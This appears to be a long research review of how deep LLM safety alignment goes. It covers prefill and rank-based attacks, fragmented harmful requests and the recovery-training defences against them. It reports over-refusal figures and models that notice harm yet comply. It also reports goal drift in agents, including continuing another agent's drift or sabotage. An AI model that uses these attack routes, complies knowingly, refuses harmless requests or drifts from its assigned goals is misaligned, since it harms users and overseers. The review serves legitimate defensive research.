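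Holding the trace fixed clearly reduced the variation in all four models tested. For GPT-OSS-20B, the remaining standard deviation averaged 0.003. The outcome therefore can't always be settled before the thinking begins. For many requests, though, the model refused every time, whatever its trace contained. The test doesn't show whether the model decided before the thinking in those cases or reached the same decision in every trace.

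To find where the outcome settles, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 requests per model whose outcome depended strongly on the reasoning trace. They kept the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on, and each time had the model write the rest of the trace and the answer ten times. In a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, variation in the outcome fell sharply near the start, often after one sentence. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In another model distilled from the same teacher, the same two sentences led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13. In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation declined gradually over the whole trace.

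The distilled model had learned by imitating reasoning, while GPT-OSS-20B had also been through reinforcement learning and explicit safety training. Imitation may teach a model to write what looks like deliberation without making its decision to refuse or comply depend on that deliberation. But the two models also differ in size and architecture, so the comparison can't establish whether training caused the difference between them.

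### Do the findings conflict?

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the two tests compare different things. The first-token probe compares different requests, and the resampling test compares different traces for the same request. Both results hold if most requests have a predictable outcome and the outcome of the rest depends on the thinking. The findings on GPT-OSS-20B also differ largely because of the choice of requests. Ri and colleagues averaged over all requests, most of which were settled early, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues selected the ones on which the trace mattered.

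The early prediction and the late drop are also compatible, because the two probes were trained on different distinctions. The first was trained to separate requests the model will refuse from those it will answer, and the second to separate refusals from ordinary chat. A request can look harmful throughout the thinking, which keeps the second probe's score high, even when the first probe correctly predicts from the start that the model will comply.

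Ri and colleagues also measured how well the internal states of refusing and complying traces can be told apart at each position:

$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t) \rVert^2}{V(t)}$$

Here $\mu_R(t)$ and $\mu_C(t)$ are the average states of the two groups at position $t$, and $V(t)$ is the variation within the groups. $J$ was high at the first thinking token, low through the middle and high again at the end. The same pattern appeared in five other models, including two distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This would be expected if, in both groups, the model discusses possible harm in the middle of its thinking, and the groups separate again when the answer is due. The states in the middle also depend on the sentence the model is writing, which adds variation unrelated to the outcome.

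The remaining disagreement is about what the thinking is for. Ri and colleagues describe it as largely a rationalisation after the fact. That description fits the distilled Llama model after its first sentence, but not the gradual change in GPT-OSS-20B. The effect of more thinking also depends on the model. Yin, Leong and colleagues found that cutting the thinking short made poorly aligned models refuse more often. This agrees with Ri and colleagues' results for Qwen, Olmo and Phi, but not for GPT-OSS-20B.

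### Harm that becomes visible only through reasoning

In the experiments so far, the harmful aim was present in the request, even if disguised, so a model could recognise it before thinking. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* by dividing each of 100 harmful requests into fragments, none of which stated the whole aim, and scattering them through up to 64,000 tokens of unrelated text. Each prompt ended with a neutral question. For comparison, other versions contained the full request in one piece.

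The researchers tested 15 models, most of them from 2025, and measured the share of responses that did not fully serve the harmful aim. When the request appeared in full, this share averaged 100% with no surrounding text and 95% with 64,000 tokens of surrounding text. When the model had to infer the aim from fragments, the averages were 55% and 42%, respectively. Models differed widely. With the longest surrounding text, GPT-5.2 stayed safe in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on how the fragments fitted together, and Gemini 3 Pro in 11% to 17%.

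The puzzle's difficulty does not explain why the models failed. GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed harmless aims from similar fragments 95% to 100% of the time. For the most complex arrangement in the longest text, it reconstructed every harmless aim, but only 40% of its responses to the harmful versions were safe.

For GPT-OSS-120B with the longest text, the safe share rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. Fu and colleagues also sorted the failures of the 20-billion-parameter version by reading its thinking. At low effort, in 72.7% of cases it combined the fragments without recognising the result as harmful, compared with 13.0% at high effort. The share of cases in which it noted the harm and complied anyway fell less, from 20.3% to 10.0%.

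A model has to work out a request's harmful aim before it can settle on refusing it, so thinking helps in a way that tests with visible harm can hardly detect. Some of the gain could still come from a general tendency to refuse, since Ri and colleagues found that thinking also makes GPT-OSS-20B refuse more harmless requests. However, the drop in unrecognised harm suggests that this tendency does not explain all of the gain.

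Safety training closed only part of the gap. Fu and colleagues compared a distilled 7-billion-parameter model with two safety-trained variants, one using a trained version of SafePath and the other STAR-1:

| Model | Safe when the aim is explicit | Safe when the aim is inferred | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| With SafePath | 100.0% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
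| With STAR-1 | 100.0% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

The two variants look equally safe on explicit requests, but when the aim had to be inferred, 18% of responses from the SafePath variant and 45% from the STAR-1 variant were still unsafe. The models may recognise harmful aims less often than the safe shares suggest, because a response that fails to put the fragments together also counts as safe. That probably explains why the original model was safer on the most complex arrangement (47.5% safe) than on the simplest (29.0%). Both variants also refused more than a third of the harmless XSTest requests, so some of their added safety may come from refusing anything that sounds dangerous. SafePath had the better trade-off, with safety on inferred aims rising by 48 points and over-refusal by 40, compared with 21 and 35 for STAR-1.

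## Training models to recover partway through a response

An aligned model that has started a harmful answer needs a way to stop. Ordinary safety data do not teach this, because the refusals in them start at the first token. Several groups have therefore trained models on responses that have already gone wrong.

### Recovery examples

In a recovery example, a response begins harmfully and then turns to a refusal. Qi and colleagues built theirs from 256 harmful requests $x$, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They gave the model the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to write the refusal next. At the same time they trained it on ordinary instructions $x'$ with answers $y'$:

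$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}) \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')$$

The loss on harmful requests covers only the tokens of the refusal, so the model reads the harmful beginning but does not learn to write it. The original model wrote the answers to the ordinary instructions, which helps keep behaviour on harmless requests unchanged. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the ordinary examples carried four fifths of the weight.

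The length $k$ was zero with probability 1/2, which gives a normal refusal, and otherwise was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. In one pass through the 256 requests, each length from 1 to 100 comes up only about 1.3 times on average, so the method depends on the model generalising from one length to another.

The resulting text is strange, since a harmful answer breaks off mid-sentence and a refusal follows without any transition.

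Meta has not published its alignment process for Llama 2, so the researchers could not add recovery examples to the original training. They fine-tuned the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat instead. The table gives attack success rates before and after:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
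| Optimised text added to the request (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

In the last four tests the model wrote its own opening, so the training also helped when nobody had supplied a harmful beginning. The improvement was smallest against optimised text, perhaps because that text stays in the request and keeps influencing every later token.

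The model lost little helpfulness. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, a difference that could be sampling error.

### Beyond the trained positions

The longest prefill in that test was 40 tokens, well within the range of lengths used in training. Zhang and colleagues tested much longer prefills on a version of Gemma-2-9b-it trained by the same method. After 500 harmful tokens, it refused 47.0% to 61.3% of the time, depending on the benchmark, while the original model refused at most 1.3% of the time.

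Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery training only pushes the point of failure deeper. This fairly describes the trend, since the model refused steadily less often as the prefill grew. But it still recovered about half the time at 500 tokens, where it should have done little better than the original model if it had learned to recover only at the positions it was trained on.

Developers could extend this method by training with longer harmful beginnings. The loss does not limit $k$ to 100, but developers would need long harmful answers to train on, and an attacker could still supply a beginning longer than any used in training.

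Recovery training also carries over poorly to disguised requests, at least on Gemma. AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the request, succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained model and 92% of the time against the original.

Later fine-tuning can quickly undo late recovery. After only 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the Gemma model's refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. But Qi and colleagues found that their model lost less safety than the original during harmless fine-tuning, although harmful fine-tuning still broke its safety. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, a recovery-trained Llama 2 model gave harmful responses to 4.4% of harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 21.4% for the ordinary model.

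Both results could hold if harmless fine-tuning removes a model's ability to recover partway through a response sooner than it removes refusal at the start. The encouraging 4.4% figure came from a test separate from the prefill test, while Zhang and colleagues measured what happened after 100 harmful tokens. The models and fine-tuning settings also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

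### Young's recovery penalty

Young derives a similar remedy from theory. If the opening settles how harmful a response is, the standard objective gives later positions no gradient, so Young adds a term that does:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\text{Harm}(y)\big] + \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}(1-p_t)\Big] + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $Q$ is a collection of harmful texts and $p_t$ is the probability that the next token is a recovery word such as "Sorry". The constant $\mu$ sets the size of the penalty for failing to recover, and the discount $\gamma$, which is at most 1, shrinks the penalty at later positions.

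Consider one harmful beginning at which the harm is already settled. Let $p_0$ be the base model's probability of writing a recovery word there. The model can raise this probability to $p$ at the lowest KL cost by multiplying the probabilities of all recovery words by one factor and those of all other words by another. The problem then has a single unknown:

$$\min_p\;\; \mu\gamma^{\,t-1}(1-p) + p\log\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

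Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \mu\gamma^{\,t-1}$$

The penalty therefore adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of turning back. If the base model turns back with probability 1% and $\mu = 5$, the probabilities are:

| Position | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 50 | 60% | 18% |
| 100 | 60% | 6% |
| 500 | 60% | 1% |

A seemingly negligible discount removes nearly all of the protection by position 500. However, these are probabilities for a single token, whereas prefill tests count a refusal anywhere in a stretch of text. If a model had an independent 6% chance of starting to refuse at each token, it would do so within 50 tokens 95% of the time.

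By the same arithmetic, 1% seems an optimistic starting point. The original Gemma model refused within 50 tokens in 1.3% of cases on one benchmark, or about 0.026% per token. Adding 5 to the log-odds raises this to 3.7% per token, or about 85% within 50 tokens. Young notes that if the starting probability were one in a million, the log-odds would have to rise by about 13.8 to give an even chance of turning back at a given token.

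Young also sees a trade-off between depth and capability, because recovering at every position requires a large total divergence from the base model. In the example with $\gamma = 1$, each position adds about 2.1 to the KL divergence, so the total grows in proportion to length. This probably overstates the problem, because the KL term in the objective weights each text by how likely the trained model is to write it, and an aligned model hardly ever writes long harmful answers.

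Young's appendix corrects for this by multiplying the shift by the ratio of how often $Q$ contains a harmful beginning to how often the model writes it. With a ratio of 1,000, even the weak penalty at position 100 would make the model almost certain to turn back. The actual downside depends on how far the change spreads to harmless text through shared weights. The derivation omits this spread because it assumes training can set the probabilities after each text separately.

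Reaching the optimum may also be difficult. The gradient of Young's penalty with respect to the log-odds is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0099 when $p$ is 1%. The loss on a recovery example uses $-\log p$, and its gradient is proportional to $1-p$, or 0.99. The gradient from recovery examples is therefore about a hundred times larger at the start, when the model almost never turns back. Young's work is purely theoretical, but it gives a reason why recovery examples help where more ordinary safety training would not.

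### Worst-case harmful insertions

Recovery examples always put the harmful text at the start of the response. Lyu and colleagues had found that harmful text inside a refusal is just as effective at producing harmful answers, so they trained on that case. For each request they cut a refusal off at 32 random positions and added the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer at each. They then gave every candidate a score:

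$$\Phi = \frac{1}{n}\log \pi_\theta(\text{next } n \text{ harmful tokens}) - \max_{c}\,\frac{1}{|c|}\log \pi_\theta(c)$$

where both probabilities are conditional on the text so far and $c$ ranges over four short refusal openings. If the next harmful tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5 and the best refusal opening has −3, the score is 2.5. A high score means that the model would much rather continue the harmful answer than return to refusing. The researchers picked the candidate with the highest score and trained the model to write the whole refusal from there. As the model changes during training, so does its worst case.

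The table compares attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat after this training and after plain recovery training:

| Length of harmful text | Inside a refusal: recovery examples | Inside a refusal: worst-case insertions | At the start: recovery examples | At the start: worst-case insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 18.4% | 2.7% | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| 50 tokens | 22.3% | 3.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
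| 75 tokens | 27.6% | 4.8% | 13.2% | 13.5% |
| 100 tokens | 34.3% | 5.9% | 20.9% | 21.2% |

Each kind of training worked best on the test it resembled. Training on insertions protected the start of the response nearly as well as training on recovery examples did, but recovery examples gave clearly weaker protection inside refusals. On Gemma-2-9b-it, attacks with 100 harmful tokens at the start of the response succeeded 29.2% of the time after worst-case insertion training, compared with 22.6% after plain recovery training. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, worst-case insertion training did better, at 23.1% compared with 29.0%.

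It is hard to say how much the search for the worst case contributed, because Lyu and colleagues did not include a version that inserted harmful text at random positions without choosing the worst one. The random positions alone may account for most of the improvement. Their plain recovery training was also less varied than the original, because every harmful beginning was 50 tokens long. Random lengths up to 100 tokens might have done better on the longer prefills.

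These success rates again come from keyword matching, which suits models trained to restart with stock refusals. In a separate evaluation with the standard HarmBench procedure, attacks that add optimised text to the request succeeded 2.5% of the time, down from 34.5% for the original chat model. This comparison does not show an advantage over recovery examples.

### Probabilities, ranks and PRESTO

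A model can be very likely to refuse after a harmful beginning and still have the harmful continuation among its most likely options. Suppose it originally gave the next harmful word a probability of 0.95, and recovery training raises "I", the first word of a refusal, to 0.99. The harmful word might fall to 0.0095 and still rank second. Ordinary sampling would pick it about once in a hundred times, but anyone who runs an open-weight model controls how the next token is chosen and can select the harmful word deliberately.

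*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, a paper at ICML 2026, shows that an attack can exploit this weakness in practice, using the ranks to extract harmful content from models trained with recovery examples. Young's penalty would have the same weakness, because its optimal solution multiplies the probabilities of all non-recovery words by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged.

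The ICML paper's remedy, PRESTO, adds a term to the training objective that limits how much attention the model pays to the tokens of a harmful beginning. A model that mostly ignores those tokens should predict something closer to the start of an ordinary response, where it has learned to refuse and where continuing the harmful text would make little sense. This fits Kwon's finding that blocking attention to a prefill greatly reduced harmful content.

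Under the rank-based attack, PRESTO improved the average StrongREJECT score, which grades how useful a harmful response would be, by a factor of up to 4.7 across three open models. That figure is the best case, and a ratio does not show how much harmful content remained. Restricting attention this way could also harm ordinary writing, because a model has to attend to its own earlier words to stay coherent. The restriction must therefore apply to harmful beginnings and very little else.

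### Penalising what the base model prefers

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* proposes a method that never shows the model a recovery. It has two parts. In one, the model learns to imitate a teacher whose raw scores exaggerate the difference between the aligned model and its base model:

$$z_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\,z_{\text{aligned}} - 0.2\,z_{\text{base}}$$

If the aligned model gives a token a score of 2 and the base model gives it 4, the teacher's score is 1.6. The model being trained imitates the teacher on school mathematics problems, to preserve general ability. The other part of the method uses harmful answers. At each point in an answer, it finds the 100 tokens that the base model favours most over the aligned model, and penalises the squares of the scores that the model being trained gives them.

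The penalty is imprecise. Most of these tokens are punctuation, formatting and common words rather than harmful content. Because the penalty squares the scores, it also pushes negative scores up towards zero as well as positive scores down, so a token with a negative score would become more likely.

The method nevertheless reduced the success of prefill attacks on four models, though by very different amounts:

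| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Scores on five general benchmarks changed by at most 1.2 points. The comparison with recovery examples used only Llama 2, where recovery examples reduced the rate to 0.8%. Llama 2 was too easy a test to show which method works better, because both brought the rate close to zero. Each model also has only one prefill rate, so the results do not show how far into a response the protection extends.

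### A token for starting again

In 2024, researchers trained a model to write a special backtracking token when its response had become unsafe. The system then discarded the response up to that token, and the model started again.

Backtracking removes the harmful text from the context and returns the model to the first token, where its refusal training is strongest. After an ordinary recovery, that text remains and may lead the model to resume the harmful answer, as the insertion tests suggest. Any-Depth Alignment gets a similar benefit without retraining by repeating the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

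The model still has to detect the problem partway through, so training for backtracking must cover the same range of harmful beginnings as the other methods. As with Any-Depth Alignment, some harmful text may already have reached the user, and anyone running the model themselves could disable the protection, in this case by blocking the backtracking token.

### Starting from flawed reasoning

Reasoning models can also go wrong in their thinking, before the answer begins. RECAP, a 2025 method, uses reinforcement learning to teach them to abandon bad reasoning. In part of the training, the model starts with reasoning it did not write, which leads towards helping with harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. The model continues from there, and its reward depends on the final response.

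Using both kinds of flawed reasoning matters because a model that learned to refuse whenever its thinking looked suspicious would lose reward on the harmless requests. By contrast, the ordinary data used with recovery examples show harmless answers that run smoothly from start to finish, with no mistaken refusals that turn into help.

Rewarding only the final response also avoids the problem seen in Google's accidental experiment, where a penalty on the reasoning suppressed open discussion of shortcuts. But the model can earn full reward by ignoring its reasoning and answering well, so a good score would not prove that the reasoning had improved.

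Like any reinforcement learning that starts from a bad beginning, this works only if the model already recovers sometimes. A reasoning model may be more likely to recover than an ordinary chat model because it has a lot of text in which to change course before it answers.

### Over-refusal and lost ability

Recovery training did little to make Gemma turn back in the middle of harmless answers, which is a possible side effect of teaching a model to turn back. Zhang and colleagues found that the recovery-trained model refused 12.8% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest, compared with 14.0% for the original. On seven ordinary benchmarks, its refusal rates were within half a percentage point of the original's.

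The same researchers say that recovery training generally causes substantial over-refusal, and they report an increase on Llama 2. The Gemma figures don't support a claim that broad. The effect probably depends on the model and on the harmless data in the training mix. Qi and colleagues used general instructions, which teach the model to keep answering on everyday subjects but give it little practice with harmless answers that sound dangerous. Adding such answers would be a natural improvement.

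These tests mostly let the model answer from the beginning, so they provide little evidence about how it continues harmless text that someone else has started. A better test would give the model half of a safe answer on a sensitive subject, such as how to store household chemicals, and count how often it stops before finishing. Young raises the related concern that refusing partway can be worse than finishing with proper context. An answer about chemicals that stops before the warnings could leave the reader less safe.

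The study that introduced worst-case insertion includes no measurements of over-refusal or general ability, so the method's safety gains are hard to compare with those of plain recovery training.

### ShallowDefend: deciding early and openly

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026), from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Davis, takes the opposite approach. Its designers argue that if a short opening determines the rest of a response, that opening is the best place for a safety decision. Before replying, the model writes an assessment of what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, followed by a label giving its decision to comply or refuse.

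The method mainly targets conversations in which a user spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. The designers used GRPO to train the model on these conversations and an equal number of harmless ones, rewarding only the last turn. One version of the reward checks the model's label against the known type of conversation. The other uses a separate classifier to judge the reply and lets the model choose a third label, for redirecting the user safely.

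In the table, "safe responses" is an average over five sets of harmful conversations. XSB is a second test of over-refusal, and MT-Bench rates conversation quality from 1 to 10.

| Model | Safe responses | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, XSB | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 6.20 |
| With the two-label format, untrained | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% | 5.61 |
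| Trained with the label reward | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% | 5.86 |
| Trained with the classifier reward | 92.9% | 21.6% | 50.0% | 5.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% | 6.08 |
| With the two-label format, untrained | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% | 7.33 |
| Trained with the label reward | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% | 7.36 |
| Trained with the classifier reward | 87.6% | 16.8% | 42.6% | 6.96 |

The safety gains are large and extend to attacks written by people, which the training did not include. On those attacks, Qwen's share of safe responses rose from 22.3% to 75.2% with the label reward. *ShallowDefend* calls the loss of helpfulness modest, but that is hard to accept because the same model went from refusing about one in six of the harmless XSB requests to refusing more than half. Much of the increase in refusals came from the format alone, before any training. General knowledge and reasoning scores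 barely changed, but those tests bypassed the chat format, so they would not have detected problems in ordinary conversations.

Removing the decision label but keeping the assessment did the most damage of any change the designers tested. Safety fell on every test, and against the human-written attacks it fell below that of the original model. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less and mainly increased over-refusal. Committing to a label apparently provides most of the protection, while the assessment helps the model choose the right label.

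The designers confirmed this by overwriting the label. When they set it to "refuse", even the untrained models gave safe replies every time. When they set it to "comply", the untrained models mostly gave harmful replies, but the trained models' replies were much safer. Training had therefore changed the reply as well as the label, although the reward for one version was not based on the reply's content.

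In a further test, closer to recovery, the designers forced the label to "refuse" and then supplied the first tokens of a harmful reply. In the untrained models, a handful of tokens removed most of the protection. The trained Llama model held up well after a few tokens but weakened gradually as the harmful text grew. The trained Qwen model gained little, and with longer harmful text it did no better than its untrained version. Training a model to decide early, even explicitly, does not teach it to recover from a long harmful beginning. The designers accept this limit because they assume that users control only their own messages, as in a hosted service that does not allow prefills. That assumption fails for open-weight models, so those models would still need some kind of recovery training.

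## Whether trained behaviour lasts through long outputs, conversations and tasks

A model needs to refuse a request only once, but if a system prompt tells it to reply in French, it has to keep doing so for the whole conversation. Honesty, a stable character and an assigned goal also have to last. Length can strain such behaviour in three ways, depending on what is added to the model's context. In a single long output, the model adds only its own writing. In a conversation, the user's messages come between the replies, and some of them change what the model should do. In a long agent task, where the model acts through tools, the context also fills up with the results of its earlier actions. An agent that has bought the wrong shares still owns them, so to return to its goal it has to sell them as well as buy better ones.

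### One long output

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) measured instruction following word by word. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had to rewrite meaningless text using a list of rules, each replacing one word with another. A program computed the right word for every position, so 2,958 requests gave 642,430 trials at known positions. The share of correct replacements fell as the answer went on and as the number of rules grew. The model could follow about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when the text had the highest density of words to replace.

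The decline also appears in ordinary writing. Kutomanov summarises LongGenBench, which tests answers of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens against requirements for particular places in the text. Models departed noticeably from the instructions after 4,000 tokens, and increasingly so towards 16,000. At that length, Qwen2-72B met only 24.0% of the place-specific requirements.

Some of these failures may come from stopping early rather than forgetting. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini wrote seven sections on average when asked for 100, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two. A missing section fails every requirement on it, so a fair test of late behaviour would count only the sections the model wrote.

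Newer reasoning models can keep up a simple task for much longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then a list of words whose numbers they had to add up. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one response and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested could add no more than six.

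### Conversations

In an early experiment, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama-2-70B-chat talk to each other under different system prompts (*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*). At each of eight rounds, they replaced the latest message with a test question and used a program to score the reply, for example by the probability that it was in French. Across 200 conversations, the model followed its own system prompt less as the rounds went on and gradually took up the other copy's instruction, which it could know only from that copy's messages.

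Later models last longer but still decline. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, collected constraints from real conversations, such as avoiding pronouns, and tested eleven models over 50 turns. A turn counted as correct only if the reply met every constraint in force. The table gives the fall in accuracy from the first turn to the last:

| Constraints | Average of all models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (the best model) |
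|---|---|---|
| One, from the start | 26% | at most 12% |
| Three, from the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, rising to three | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | at most 12% |

The result in the third row is partly due to three constraints being harder to meet than one. But once all three applied, models given them gradually also did worse than models given them all at once. When a new constraint replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41, and then usually fell faster than before.

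A user may also reveal a task piece by piece. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split benchmark instructions into fragments and had a simulated user supply at most one per turn. Over six tasks and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the scores of 15 models fell by an average of 39%. In a further test of two models, the number of fragments varied from one to eight, and splitting an instruction into two fragments was enough to cause most of the drop.

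The comparisons below, on four of the tasks, help to show why:

| How the information arrives | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All fragments in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One fragment per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One per turn, repeating the earlier ones each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One per turn, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

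In the last row, the final message contains everything the model needs, as in the second row, but the scores are 14 to 18 points lower. The only difference is the earlier conversation. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to propose complete answers too early, filling in missing details with assumptions, and then rely on those answers.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop in performance to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not to a lack of ability. This seems right for the early turns, when the model has to guess what the user wants. It can't be the whole explanation, because some of the drop remained after the user had stated everything.

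### Character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift in models' internal states during conversations. They had three open models play 275 roles and averaged the internal states for each role. They used the direction from the average role to the model's default behaviour to measure how much the model was acting as its usual assistant. In each of four areas, they ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near their default when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

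The number of turns may matter less than what people say in them. A statistical model given only the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the scale, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Conversations about distress become more intimate as they continue, so a curve that falls with conversation length may mainly reflect changes in what users say. Asking the same test question at several turns, as Li and colleagues did, would separate the effect of length from the effect of the messages.

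Moving away from the default is not always harmful, since the model may simply be playing an angel. But replies near the default were very rarely harmful, and the position after one turn correlated moderately with harmful answers on the next (0.39 to 0.52). Lu and colleagues therefore tried to limit the movement directly. If $h$ is the internal state, $v$ the assistant direction (scaled to length one) and $\tau$ a minimum position, their method replaces $h$ with

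$$h - v\,\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

If the minimum is 5 and the state is at 2, the method adds 3 units of $v$. If the state is already above 5, it adds nothing. The method cut harmful responses to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four general benchmarks. The evidence that it also works late in a conversation comes from individual case studies.

### Goals in agent tasks

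Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one setting, the system prompt gave the agent the goal of reducing emissions but told it to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. The researchers varied the length of this profit phase and measured drift from the emissions goal over the next ten steps. If an undisturbed agent puts 80% of its budget into low-emission shares and the tested agent puts in 60%, the drift score is 0.2.

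Drift increased with the length of the profit phase in all four models, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, although in the hardest condition it kept a few it should have sold. The models generally failed to sell old shares more often than they bought new ones of the wrong kind.

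At the end of the runs that also included pressure to keep pursuing profit, the researchers asked each agent what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini usually did. GPT-4o mini's answer matched its behaviour, so it had apparently lost track of the goal rather than hidden a change. What a model says and what it does can differ, so *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) measures separately whether a model can recall a constraint and whether it complies. Neither test measures honesty in general, which would require asking questions with known answers at different points in a long conversation.

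### Continuing from earlier bad actions

Newer agents look almost immune to drift if they start the task themselves. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment test with profit as the goal and persistent messages urging the agent to cut emissions. They measured drift from the current holdings:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

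Here $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in shares that fit the goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in shares that conflict with it, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. An agent with 80% of its budget in shares that fit the goal and 20% in shares that conflict with it scores 0.2. The scores of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other newer models stayed at essentially zero over 30 steps.

The researchers then had each model take over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued to drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably. In a harder version, where GPT-4o mini had first pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps.

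This is the agent version of writing the start of a harmful answer for a model. A test in which the model starts the task itself can miss the weakness, just as an ordinary refusal test does. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. In a simulated emergency room, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over from an agent under pressure. The assigned goal was to treat insured patients first, so a model that treated the sickest patients first counted as drifting. A low drift score therefore shows that the agent obeyed its system prompt, which does not always mean it behaved well.

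UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a similar design to test for sabotage of research. The model receives a history that already contains sabotage, and the evaluators check whether it reports and corrects the problem or continues the sabotage. The institute describes this as less direct evidence than a test with no prior history, because a model may never encounter such a history in real use. But it can when several models share a research environment and one takes over another's work.

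### Testing the explanations

One explanation for these declines is that the model attends less to an instruction as more text follows it. Li and colleagues measured this in one attention head of Llama-2-7B over 12 conversations. The share of attention on the system prompt was nearly constant within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention spread evenly over all the text, that share would also have fallen steadily within each reply.

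They also tried raising the system prompt's share of the attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and reducing the rest to match. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the method improved adherence at least as much as repeating the system prompt did, for the same loss of accuracy on general knowledge questions. But extra attention to an instruction would probably make a model follow it better regardless of what caused the drift.

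The position of an instruction does affect whether models follow it. In MMMT-IF, another benchmark that Kutomanov summarises, requirements accumulate over conversations of up to 20 turns. Repeating them all at the end of the input increased the share that models met by 22.3 percentage points. This fits the recovery that Canaverde and colleagues saw after replacing a constraint. Their result also shows that a model can still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation.

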